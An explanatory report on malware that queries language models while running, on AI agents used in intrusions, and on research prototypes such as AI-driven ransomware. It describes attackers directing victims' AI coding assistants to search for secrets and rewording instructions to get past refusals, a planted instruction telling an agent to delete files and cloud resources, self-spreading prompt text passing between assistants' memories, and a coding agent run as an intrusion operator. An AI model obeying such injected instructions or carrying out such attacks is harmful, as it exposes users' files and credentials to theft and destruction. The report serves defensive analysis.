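# Autonomous Malware Driven by Language Models and What It Implies for Forecasts of Offensive Cyber Capability

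## What counts as malware driven by a language model?

Malware is software written to damage a computer, steal from it or take control of it. For most of its history, it has done only what its author programmed in advance. In 2025, security researchers began to report malware that sends a question to a language model while running on a victim's machine, then runs what the model returns. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Over the same period, some attackers have handed large parts of a break-in to AI systems that work from the attacker's side. Headlines tend to call all of this "AI malware", even though the programs and systems involved have very different abilities.

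### Malware and break-ins

The payload is the part of malware that does the harm. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files, and the criminals demand money for the key. Other payloads steal passwords or create a way for the attacker to get back in later. To keep controlling malware after installing it, an attacker needs a communication channel, called command and control (C2). Usually the malware contacts a server that the attacker runs and downloads instructions from it. Defenders look for that traffic, and blocking it can leave the malware without instructions.

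Attackers seldom want the first machine they get into, so they spread from it to others in the same network. This is called lateral movement, and it often takes a person at a keyboard, stolen passwords and a good deal of trial and error. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) cite both cases in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* and point out that every worm so far has carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it exploited was enough to interrupt it.

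Some of the flaws that attackers exploit are zero-days, which the software's vendor does not know about and so cannot have fixed. Others are one-days, which have been disclosed but not yet patched everywhere. One-days can still cause serious damage. WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited a flaw whose patch had been out for months. The danger from a one-day depends largely on how fast an attacker can turn a published warning into a working attack, compared with how fast everyone else installs the fix.

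### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue the text it is given (the prompt). Computer code is also text, so a model can write commands and whole programs. Most people use a model through its developer's service. Software that uses such a service sends an API key, a secret string that links each request to a customer's account, and the developer can refuse a request or cancel the key. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers produced by training, and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't refuse requests or cut off access.

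On its own, a language model only returns text. To act, it has to run as an agent, in a loop with tools, so that it can take an action, receive the result and act again. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists four abilities that make a model an agent: taking in input from its surroundings, planning and carrying out several steps, calling outside tools or running code, and updating its memory based on what happened.

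The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Guan and colleagues used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Earlier evaluators had dismissed models of this class as too weak for serious attacks. Guan and colleagues argue that such models reason well enough but lack technical knowledge, and that a harness can supply much of it when needed. If so, knowing which model an attacker uses is a poor guide to what the attacker can do with it.

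### Five kinds

The cases sort fairly well by where the model does its work and how much it decides.

**AI-written malware** is malware that a language model helped write but that uses no model when it runs. In June 2026 an intruder used such a script to map an organisation's network, and the security firm Huntress recovered it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) lists the signs that a model helped write it: a server name still set to a placeholder, more fallback methods than necessary, gaudy console colours, and a title that included the claim "100% Working".

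**Model-querying malware** gets commands or code from a language model while it runs. One example is LAMEHUG, an information stealer that queries a model hosted on Hugging Face for commands to survey the victim's machine. *AI Malware*, an overview by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, reports that LAMEHUG has been attributed with moderate confidence to the state-sponsored group APT28.

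**Model-directed malware** queries a language model and lets the model choose its next action. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that makes each choice by a vote among up to four commercial models. Cisco Talos, the security research group where Fetterman works, has no confirmation that anyone has used it on real victims.

In an **agent-run intrusion**, the AI agent runs on the attacker's machines, and no AI runs on the victim's. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the attackers ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as an operator that executed commands itself. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes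 newer breaches by attackers using Cairn, an open-source agent framework.

An **adaptive worm** is self-copying malware that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. Guan and colleagues built a laboratory example and released it only inside an isolated network.

These kinds can overlap. An adaptive worm is also model-directed, and an agent that runs an intrusion may write ordinary malware along the way. Some programs reported in the news belong to none of the five. Akamai, a network and security company, found malware that hides its traffic among ordinary requests to AI services, and it also cites SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators used OpenAI's API for command and control. Both use an AI service to hide or relay communications, but no model works on the attack. Conventional programs that only use an AI product's name to tempt people into installing them are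 even further from the five kinds.

Security firms differ in how broadly they define the category. Recorded Future counts malware that depends on a language model either in its core development or while it runs, including malware written by AI. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) also includes malware that targets or exploits AI systems, for instance by stealing credentials for them. Totals from different firms may therefore cover different kinds of malware.

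### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Writers on the subject use "autonomous" in at least three senses. It can mean that no human gives commands once the program is running, that a model chooses among the available actions, or that the program keeps itself running and copies itself without resources from its author. A program can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Case | Runs without human commands | Model chooses the next action | Sustains and copies itself |
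|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes |
| CLOSEDQUORUM, 2026 | Yes, by design | Yes, from a set list | No |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | For the most part | Yes | No |
| Laboratory worm of Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

WannaCry ran without an operator and had no intelligence of any kind, so the absence of a human cannot be what is new about malware driven by a language model. Fetterman identifies the new feature of CLOSEDQUORUM as "effort displacement", meaning that a whole phase of the attack passes from the operator to the system and continues while the operator sleeps. This changes how the attacker works, but the program's author made it possible by reducing the phase to a short menu of options, and picking from a menu is much easier than planning an intrusion. CLOSEDQUORUM also depends on accounts with commercial AI providers, which can close them.

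The laboratory worm runs an open-weight model on the machines it captures, so a model provider cannot stop it by refusing requests or cancelling accounts. This third sense of the word should worry people most, and it has the least evidence from the field.

### Recorded Future's maturity model

The five-level AI Malware Maturity Model proposed by Recorded Future is the closest thing to a common scale. At level 1 (Experimenting), people build prototypes and demonstrations. At level 2 (Adopting), attackers use language models for familiar tasks such as writing phishing emails and code. At level 3 (Optimizing), they use the model during the attack itself to generate commands or adapt code in near real time. At level 4 (Transforming), frameworks designed around AI plan and use tools with a human still in the loop. At level 5 (Scaling), agents run entire campaigns without human oversight.

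Recorded Future put nearly all public cases up to November 2025 at levels 1 to 3. It placed only the Anthropic espionage case at level 4, called even that rating contested because humans still stepped in at some decision points, and found no verified case at level 5. The company sells threat intelligence and ends the overview by promoting its product, which may give it a reason to exaggerate the danger. The overview mostly plays the danger down, although customers also pay for help sorting real threats from hype.

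The scale is useful for checking exaggerated claims in press releases, but it combines how much the AI does with how seriously anyone is using it. Recorded Future puts PromptLock, ransomware that uses a model to read the victim's files and write the ransom note, at level 1 because it came from an academic project. An attacker who uses a chatbot to draft phishing emails ranks one level higher. By the same rule, the laboratory worm would rank at the lowest level because it is a prototype, even though it ran without an operator, which is the defining feature of the highest level. Separate measures would be better for forecasting, because attackers can start using a technique that works in a laboratory without improving it.

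### Worms made of text

Researchers also use the word "worm" for a different problem, in which the AI system is the victim. Many people now run AI assistants that keep memory files, wake on a schedule and post in shared chat channels. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied what happens when an assistant reads hostile text in such a channel. The assistant may save the text, or a paraphrase, in its notes. Later it loads those notes as part of its instructions, acts on them, and posts a message that passes the same content to other assistants, where the cycle repeats.

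Zha and Wang demonstrated this in controlled tests on three open-source agent frameworks. Their text passed through three hops between different frameworks and needed no human click after the first exposure. Each assistant does only what its permissions allow, so the attack involves no traditional flaw and ordinary access controls failed to stop it. The defence they propose keeps tainted notes from re-entering the assistant's decisions. They also observe that reading can be more dangerous than writing for such systems, because what the assistant reads may change what it decides to do.

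Guan and colleagues rightly treat self-replicating prompts as separate from their own subject, adaptive worms. An adaptive worm uses a language model to attack ordinary computers through ordinary weaknesses, whereas a self-replicating prompt can spread only where AI assistants are already in use. We can therefore learn little about one from evidence about the other.

### Where the evidence comes from

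Public knowledge of all this rests on four kinds of source, each with its own blind side.

Incident response is the closest to the harm. Investigators called in after a break-in work from what the intruder left on the victim's systems, as Huntress did with the script from June 2026, so they know there was a victim. But they see only the break-ins that somebody notices. A command looks the same whether a person or an agent typed it, so investigators often have to infer the use of AI from style.

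AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such logs record attackers' requests in their own words, more directly than any other source. But the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and it covers only one company's models. In 560 of the accounts, the model was used to develop malware, but the company often cannot tell whether the malware ever ran on a victim's machine. It also cannot follow attackers who stop using its models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) draws on prompt logs that attackers carelessly left on machines running AI coding tools. It includes one attacker who switched from a model with safeguards to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Logs of this kind cover models from different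 providers, but they over-represent careless attackers.

Most specimens come from uploads to shared repositories, mainly VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files against many antivirus products. Malware that calls a commercial model usually has to carry an API key and ready-made prompts, and researchers can search for both. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search over a year of uploads that found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 distinct keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* notes that most of these files were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key, but the search also led to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this type. Cisco Talos has since released a toolkit called CAIRN (unrelated to the attackers' Cairn framework), which Fetterman presents as a way to find such traces in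 file metadata without running the file. These searches miss AI-written malware that carries no trace of a model, and agent-run intrusions that leave no file to upload. They also cannot show that a specimen works. For example, Talos never saw CLOSEDQUORUM complete a run, because its public build held placeholder keys.

An upload does not show that the malware had a victim either. The best source on victims is telemetry, the records that security products send back from customers' machines. Unit 42 searched its customers' endpoints for 405 samples with some link to AI and found 12 of them (*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, 2026). The rest were largely research code, tests by security teams, and conventional malware with AI branding. Telemetry covers only machines that run the vendor's product, and a search for known files will miss uncatalogued variants. A bigger limitation here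 is that Unit 42 published in August 2026 but its endpoint records run only from December 2024 to June 2025. They end before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign and more than a year before CLOSEDQUORUM came to light. The 12 samples belonged to five families, the largest of them FunkSec, a ransomware strain that researchers believe a language model helped to write. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the five as calling a model while running.

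## What does the malware found so far use language models for?

Some malware calls a language model while running, although Unit 42's endpoint search found none. Six families, not counting research projects such as PromptLock, have public analyses detailed enough to show what the model does. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, found the earliest one known to have been used in a live operation. The antivirus company ESET found one for Android phones, Cisco Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM, and Google's threat analysts have described the other three.

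The malware families differ in whether the model receives any information about the victim's machine. If it receives none, the attacker could have sent the same request from their own computer, tested the answer and stored it in the malware. Calling the model from the victim's machine might then help to hide the attack, but it wouldn't let the malware do anything new. This applies to LAMEHUG, HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX. A live model is easier to justify in QUIETVAULT and PROMPTSPY, where it can examine files or a screen. CLOSEDQUORUM is harder to classify, because its models only choose from a short list of options.

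| Malware | What the model does | Model | Found | Real victims known? | Did the model's part work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (Google's name: PROMPTSTEAL) | Writes Windows commands | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | CERT-UA, July 2025 | Real targets in Ukraine, losses unpublished | Yes, at least once |
| HONESTCUE | Writes the code for a second stage | Gemini | Google, September 2025 | No | No published results |
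| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google, June 2025 | No | Self-update switched off |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches files for secrets | Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, through tools on the victim's machine | Nx attack, August 2025 | Yes | In a minority of cases |
| PROMPTSPY | Picks taps and swipes on a phone | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | ESET; Google added detail in May 2026 | None reported | No published results |
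| CLOSEDQUORUM | Votes on the next action | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Cisco Talos, September 2026 | No | Nobody has seen a full run |

### Writing commands

CERT-UA, part of Ukraine's state communications agency, the SSSCIP, discovered LAMEHUG on 10 July 2025 and reported it publicly a week later. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the attackers took over an email account and used it to email Ukrainian executive bodies, posing as a ministry representative. The attached archive contained a program named to look like a document. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, makes the same link without that qualifier and lists PROMPTSTEAL as another name for the program.

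Once the victim opens it, LAMEHUG sends two requests in plain English to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model runs on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and using AI models, so the malware doesn't need to include it. One request is for commands that record the machine's hardware, running programs, network settings and place in the organisation's directory of users and computers. The other is for commands that gather Office, PDF and text documents from the folders where people usually keep them. Each time, the model returns a line of Windows commands, which LAMEHUG runs without checking. It then sends the results to a server. Meanwhile, the victim sees a decoy document in one version and a decoy AI image generator in others.

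These requests used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, according to Simonovich's *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025), a study for the security company Cato Networks. The tokens were probably stolen, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).

CERT-UA recorded one of the model's replies, which Simonovich reproduces. It is a chain of about twenty routine queries using standard Windows tools. The reply could hardly have been more sophisticated, because LAMEHUG sends the model the same two requests from every victim's machine and gives it no information about the machine. Replies may differ between runs, but only by chance, so a stored list of commands would have collected the same information.

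*The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reaches the same conclusion about LAMEHUG and several other incidents from the summer of 2025. It argues that the attackers would have done better to generate the code on their own systems, where they could test it. Code that a model writes on each victim's machine varies between runs, and Wiz found that it seemed to have failed in a number of cases. Each call to an AI service probably also leaves a record with the provider.

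The best argument for LAMEHUG's design is concealment. Antivirus products recognise a lot of malware by its signature, a stretch of code or text that they have seen before, and LAMEHUG's commands are not in the file for them to find. Simonovich concludes that signature detection fails against it. That seems too strong, since the malware's requests to the model are in the file and never change, and he lists how easy they are to identify as a sign of poor operational security. The commands also look ordinary when they run, because administrators use the same tools every day. But a program that runs twenty of them in a row and then copies every document it can find is behaving suspiciously, regardless of who or what wrote its commands.

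Simonovich thinks APT28 was testing an idea. The scripts were basic and lacked the group's usual evasion techniques, several variants were in circulation, and Russian hackers have often tried out new tools on Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the campaign its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations, and reports that later samples were obfuscated and communicated with their operators differently. The campaign could have been both an experiment and a live operation, and APT28 evidently thought it worth continuing. It is unclear how much the group gained, because SSSCIP says which kind of office received the emails, but not how many people opened the attachment or what documents the malware stole.

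### Writing code on the spot

Attackers often deliver malware in stages. A small program gets onto the machine first and then fetches the one that does the damage. HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, uses a language model for part of the first program's work. According to the February 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, the malware sends a fixed request to Gemini, Google's language model, and receives C# source code. It compiles the code and runs it in memory, without saving it as a file. That code then downloads and starts another piece of malware.

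The model supplies only a downloader, one of an attacker's most ordinary tools. The request never varies, so the author could have stored the answer in the malware. As with LAMEHUG, the advantage is that a scanner inspecting the file won't find the incriminating part, and here no copy of it remains on the disk afterwards either. Google Threat Intelligence Group also points out that the request would probably not seem malicious to anyone who didn't know it came from malware. This is a problem for AI companies because a model can refuse a request that looks harmful, but programmers have many legitimate reasons to want code that downloads a file.

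Nobody has connected HONESTCUE to a known group or a real victim. The samples came from a single VirusTotal account and differed in small ways, as if someone were making changes and checking which antivirus products detected them. Google suspects the developer is one person or a small group with modest skills, still at the proof-of-concept stage. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, probably by mistake, as malware that modifies itself with help from Gemini. The wording is nearly identical to Google's earlier description of PROMPTFLUX.

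PROMPTFLUX is a Windows script that Google identified in early June 2025. It opens a decoy installer to keep the user occupied and contacts Gemini in the background. In one version, a module called "Thinking Robot" regularly requests new code for evading antivirus software and logs the responses. Another version requests a rewrite of the whole program every hour. The rewrites are meant to keep antivirus signatures for earlier copies from matching later ones.

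Google caught PROMPTFLUX before it had been properly tried. In the "Thinking Robot" version, the developer had disabled the function that would have updated the program and had limited its calls to Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTFLUX, as it stood, could not compromise a network or device, and Google shut down the accounts and other assets behind it. The filenames suggest that the developer was after money and meant to trick a wide range of people into opening it.

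Of the three families that send a language model no information about the victim, PROMPTFLUX has the best reason to call one. Defenders soon learn to recognise a stored answer, but a steady supply of new versions might evade them. Virus writers in the 1990s were already building programs that used fixed rules to scramble their own code. A language model could in principle produce more varied disguises, but it is less dependable. Each rewritten copy has to work and to carry the decoy, the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite. If the model gets one of these wrong on a victim's machine, nobody is there to fix it, and the chain of rewrites may end. No published result shows whether Gemini could have kept the chain going for a day.

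According to the summary of the same November 2025 report, adversaries "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". This is true of LAMEHUG. But Google's table rates PROMPTFLUX, which has the most striking design in the report and gets a lot of space there, as "experimental". Someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that attackers are already using self-rewriting malware in active operations.

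Russian-linked attackers have used the CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM malware in real operations against Ukrainian organisations. To conceal the malware, they padded it with harmless filler that a language model appears to have written beforehand, and the malware itself never calls a model. LONGSTREAM's filler includes 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

### Borrowing the victim's own AI tools

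On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, on npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers get much of their code. Installing one of these versions also installed a credential stealer. Google calls the stealer QUIETVAULT, and Wiz calls the whole attack s1ngularity. QUIETVAULT took access tokens for npm and for GitHub, where programmers store code. It then looked for AI coding assistants that run from the command line, such as those for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and gave them written instructions to search the machine's files for cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. The malware posted what it found in a public GitHub repository.

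The instructions were fixed here too, but the assistant that received them had access to the victim's files. This kind of assistant is an agent, which can open a folder, look at what is there and choose where to look next. The result can therefore depend on what it finds on the machine, which was not possible with LAMEHUG's commands. The attackers also didn't need their own account with an AI company, because they used the victim's.

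Wiz considered two good reasons to use an AI assistant. Security software may trust a tool that the machine's owner installed, and researchers who run the malware on a test machine without an assistant won't see this part of it work. But Wiz ultimately attributed the choice to novelty. That explanation is convincing for the wallet search, because the instructions described filenames to match, which a few lines of ordinary code can do. An assistant would be more useful for finding a secret such as a password in the middle of someone's meeting notes.

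*The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reports, citing Wiz, that about half of the compromised systems had at least one AI assistant installed, and that theft through the assistant succeeded less than 25% of the time because the assistants rejected requests that looked suspicious. If the 25% refers to machines that had an assistant, the theft worked on at most about one compromised machine in eight. The attackers released several versions of the malware with different instructions, evidently to get past the refusals.

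QUIETVAULT has the best-documented victim of the six families. Google Cloud reports that a group it calls UNC6426 went from the poisoned package to full administrator control of an organisation's Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours. Wiz's *exploitation of s1ngularity exposed cloud keys for lateral movement* describes how the group used a stolen GitHub token to collect more secrets from the victim's GitHub environment, then got into the cloud account through a trust relationship between GitHub and Amazon.

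The role of AI in this takeover of a company's cloud is unclear. Wiz writes that the stealer used the AI tool to harvest data, including GitHub tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group treats the tokens as the stealer's main target and the AI search as a way to find additional secrets. If Google is right, UNC6426 could have stolen its token and carried out the rest of the attack without the AI search. The steps Wiz describes after the theft are familiar for an attacker with stolen credentials, and none of them needed a model on the victim's machine.

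A few weeks before the Nx attack, someone tried a more destructive version of the same technique. The attacker broke into the build process of the Amazon Q extension for a popular code editor and inserted an instruction directing the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Wiz, the attacker got the command for launching the agent wrong, and Amazon said the instruction had not run successfully in customers' environments.

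### Operating a phone's screen

ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones. Early reports focused on one modest use of AI. The malware used Gemini to pin itself to the phone's list of recent apps, which helps it keep running. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a closer look at how this works.

The malware uses Android's accessibility features, which exist to help people with disabilities, to make a text description of the screen, including its buttons and their positions. It sends this description and a goal to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its coordinates. The malware then simulates that gesture on the screen. The goal and the rest of the request come from different parts of the program, which Google takes as a sign that the developers meant to use the module for tasks besides pinning the app.

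Calling a model is better justified in PROMPTSPY than in the Windows families that only request code. Android menus differ between manufacturers, so stored coordinates would miss the right button on many phones. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini the current screen, and no attacker could have prepared an answer for every possible screen in advance.

Ordinary code can also do some of this. The description of the screen includes each button's position, and a program can search it for the right label. PROMPTSPY has a separate module that locates the "Uninstall" button and puts an invisible layer over it, so that the victim's taps have no effect. Google doesn't mention Gemini having any part in that. A model should do better than ordinary code when the menus have wording or an order that the malware's author never saw. How much better would depend on how often Gemini picks the right spot, and Google gives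 no success rate.

Google doesn't report any victims either. It disabled the assets of the people behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it on Google Play, the official Android store. Apart from its use of AI, PROMPTSPY can record the PIN or pattern that unlocks an infected phone and replay it later.

### Choosing the next action

CLOSEDQUORUM is a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Fetterman believes it is the first publicly documented Windows implant to leave its command and control to language models. It can use up to four: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Talos connected the program's developer to posts dating back to 2025 on criminal forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards.

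The program queries the models one after another. Each returns one choice from a fixed menu, and the choice with the most votes wins. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists four options. "Steal" starts three data-theft functions at once, "inject" generates malicious code and hides it inside another program's process, and "persist" keeps the malware on the machine. The fourth, "move", had no code behind it in the sample that Talos analysed, so a vote for it would presumably have done nothing. DeepSeek's vote breaks ties. If DeepSeek has not voted, Qwen's vote is used, then Mistral's, then Gemini's (Markovic, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, 2026). If no model returns a usable answer, the program sleeps and tries again later.

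The language model adds little to an ordinary scripted rule. Three of the options work, and if the program needs to do each of them once, there are only six possible orders, so the author could have picked one in advance. A model could improve on a fixed order only by responding to something about the machine that the author had not foreseen, and even then it would have to use one of the same three actions. It can't choose a different way in or switch to a neighboring machine.

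Voting improves the decision only a little. Suppose the models choose between two options, and each independently picks the better one 70% of the time. A vote among four models, with DeepSeek breaking ties, then picks the better option about 78% of the time. A majority vote among three models would do exactly as well, so the fourth adds no accuracy. The real gain from voting is probably smaller, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the models are likely to share some mistakes.

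Decipher quotes a more practical reason from Fetterman. With four providers, the program can still reach a decision when one or two of them are down or a model refuses to answer. The vote therefore compensates for the unreliability of the models, which a script wouldn't depend on.

Fetterman compares CLOSEDQUORUM with a human operator, and it looks better in that comparison. It saves the attacker's time and sends its traffic to AI services that thousands of legitimate programs use. But a fixed script would save the same time without having to contact anyone for instructions. The models would improve on both the operator and the script only if they made choices worth making, and this menu offers hardly any.

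Fetterman acknowledges that autonomy "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure limitations": models may refuse or send back malformed answers, and providers limit how many requests a customer can make. The public build can't run as it stands, but development builds show a way to insert real keys when the program is compiled, so a working copy may well exist.

### How autonomous are they?

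Nearly all of these families are autonomous in the weakest sense. They run without human commands, as does any password stealer that collects what it can and sends it to its operator. LAMEHUG is a program of this kind that queries a language model as it runs.

PROMPTSPY does worse on this test than LAMEHUG. Google Threat Intelligence Group presents it as an example of malware that can act "devoid of human supervision". The model does take over some of the tapping, but the same analysis describes operators who can restart the backdoor when the phone has gone idle and replace its Gemini keys remotely. The malware also uses a relay for remote screen sharing, which would be of little use unless somebody was watching.

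A stricter test is whether the model decides what to do next. In LAMEHUG, HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX it does not, because the developer has already decided what each piece of code is for and the model just writes it. QUIETVAULT's assistant makes such decisions within narrow limits, since it can choose where to search for secrets but cannot choose what happens to those it finds. PROMPTSPY's model chooses which gestures to make to reach a goal it was given. CLOSEDQUORUM's models come closest to running the operation, but they have only three working actions to choose from.

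The last test is whether a program can spread and keep itself going. PROMPTFLUX is the only one of the six that Google or Talos describes as trying to copy itself, onto removable drives and shared network folders. That is an old technique, and Gemini's role was to change how the copies looked. None of the six includes its own model. Five depend on a service that someone else runs, and QUIETVAULT's AI search works only if the victim has installed an assistant it can use.

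Before PROMPTSPY and CLOSEDQUORUM became public, Recorded Future judged that most AI malware still relied heavily on people and traditional tools. These two newer families leave more decisions to the model, which is some evidence that malware developers want to move in that direction, but weak evidence of what they can do, since neither family has a known victim or a published record of the model choosing well. The two families that attackers have used on real targets, LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT, date from the summer of 2025, and ordinary code could have stolen most of the data they targeted.

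## What did the first research prototypes show?

Language models have had little to decide in the malware that attackers have used so far. Researchers have given them more control in the laboratory, where a model could run most of a ransomware attack, or steal data from a network of fifty machines, without hurting anyone. The researchers also measured how often the model succeeded, which nobody has done for most real-world cases. But they chose the test conditions, and some of these made the model's task much easier.

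### BlackMamba

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the security company HYAS published BlackMamba, the first well-known prototype. It was a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, but its file contained no keylogging code. Each time it ran, it requested that code from an OpenAI model, ran it in memory and sent the stolen keystrokes out through Microsoft Teams. According to Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023), HYAS tried it against one security product, which it called industry-leading but didn't name, and often got no alerts. HYAS concluded that such malware was "virtually undetectable" by the predictive security products of the time.

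SentinelOne's *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* replied that the techniques were old. Attackers already hid their traffic in popular cloud services, varied their code and kept it in memory, and security companies had learned to watch for all of this. SentinelOne sells such protection and had an interest in defending it, but HYAS's evidence was thin. HYAS wrote "often" instead of giving a detection rate, and *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) notes that HYAS offered no performance evaluation. BlackMamba did show that a program could get working malicious code from a commercial model while running, and HONESTCUE used much the same design two and a half years later. But HYAS asked the model for only a single function and gave it no decisions to make.

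### Ransomware 3.0

Raz and colleagues, at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, wanted to know whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack without human direction, from a newly infected machine to the ransom note. Their program contains English instructions instead of the malicious code found in ordinary ransomware. It sends these instructions to a model on another computer and runs the code the model returns. If the code fails, the program sends the model the error log so it can try again.

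The attack has four stages. In the reconnaissance stage, the model writes code to describe the machine and list the user's files. In the leverage stage, it picks out files that look sensitive and tries to read them. In the launch stage, it chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files and writes the code to do it. In the notify stage, it writes the ransom note.

The researchers used two open-weight models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. They avoided commercial services, which block such requests and may suspend the account. The targets were a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that represented an industrial controller. For each target, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files in each set. The table gives the percentage of runs in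 which each task succeeded, in the order personal computer / server / controller.

| Stage | Task | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Describe the machine | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 90 |
| Reconnaissance | List the files | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Leverage | Pick out sensitive files | 100 / 90 / 100 | 70 / 70 / 70 |
| Leverage | Read their contents | 20 / 10 / 40 | 90 / 100 / 90 |
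| Launch | Choose the payload | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Launch | Steal / encrypt / destroy | 70 / 90 / 100 | 50 / 80 / 90 |
| Notify | Write the ransom note | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Some of these figures overstate the models' performance. The paper defined success at identifying sensitive files as finding all ten, but the larger model found only 69% of them on average and the smaller one 63%. On the controller, the larger model found 48% and still scored 100 in the table, so the score probably reflects only whether the task ran properly. Losing six or seven sensitive files out of ten would still hurt most victims.

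The smaller model's encryption score has a similar problem. Its code ran successfully in eight cases but implemented the cipher correctly in only one of them. An attacker could write a matching decryptor for most of the errors, but a rare one might permanently destroy the files or leave them weakly protected. This is a serious defect because ransomware gangs need victims to believe that paying will get their files back. The larger model always implemented the encryption correctly.

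Safety training limited the larger model, which usually refused to write code that would read private files. The attack continued without the files' contents, but the extortion was weaker. In the run that Raz and colleagues examined most closely, the program encrypted all nine files the model had identified, then produced a note with nothing personal in it.

The researchers also decided much of the attack in advance. Their program started on the victim's machine, with the user's permissions and a connection to a model. They fixed the order of the stages, wrote the prompt for each task and limited the payloads to three. The prompt for encryption code included an outline of the algorithm, and a prewritten routine took over if the model's code for uploading stolen files failed. The program did not try to break in, gain administrator rights, evade security software, spread to other machines or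 negotiate with the victim.

Choosing a payload was easy with the options laid out like this. The researchers considered theft right for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller, and a three-line rule could have produced the same choices. The models deviated once, when the smaller one decided to steal a server's files as well as encrypt them. Raz and colleagues treat this as a deviation, but they explain in their history of ransomware that real gangs have done both for years so that they can also threaten to publish the files.

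The models' ability to pick out sensitive files is better evidence of something new, since a malware author can't know in advance what a victim's files will be called. But the planted files had names like "Family_SSN_List.csv" and "iCloud_Passwords_Export.csv", which a keyword search would find, and the researchers don't report comparing the models with such a search. The models did worst on the controller, where many of the important files were configuration files that didn't look private.

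A full run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Raz and colleagues estimate that this costs about $0.70 at the prices of OpenAI's commercial GPT-5 model, and almost nothing with a smaller open-weight model. They argue that attackers could therefore profit from victims too small to be worth a human team's time. That is plausible, but criminals can already rent finished ransomware, so the code was never the expensive part. Any large saving would have to come from needing fewer people, and the $0.70 doesn't cover breaking into victims' systems or collecting payment, which people now do.

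They also argue that this kind of ransomware is harder to notice. In a monitored test, it produced none of the usual bursts of disk and processor activity, but it encrypted only nine files, and any ransomware would cause little activity at that scale. A more convincing advantage is that no two runs produced identical code, although scanners can still recognise the fixed requests inside the program, as with LAMEHUG.

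### The PromptLock mix-up

On 27 August 2025, ESET (2025) announced the discovery of "the first AI-powered ransomware", which it had found on VirusTotal and named PromptLock. The malware used GPT-OSS-20B to write code that searched, copied and encrypted a victim's files. ESET had not seen it used in an attack and suspected that it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

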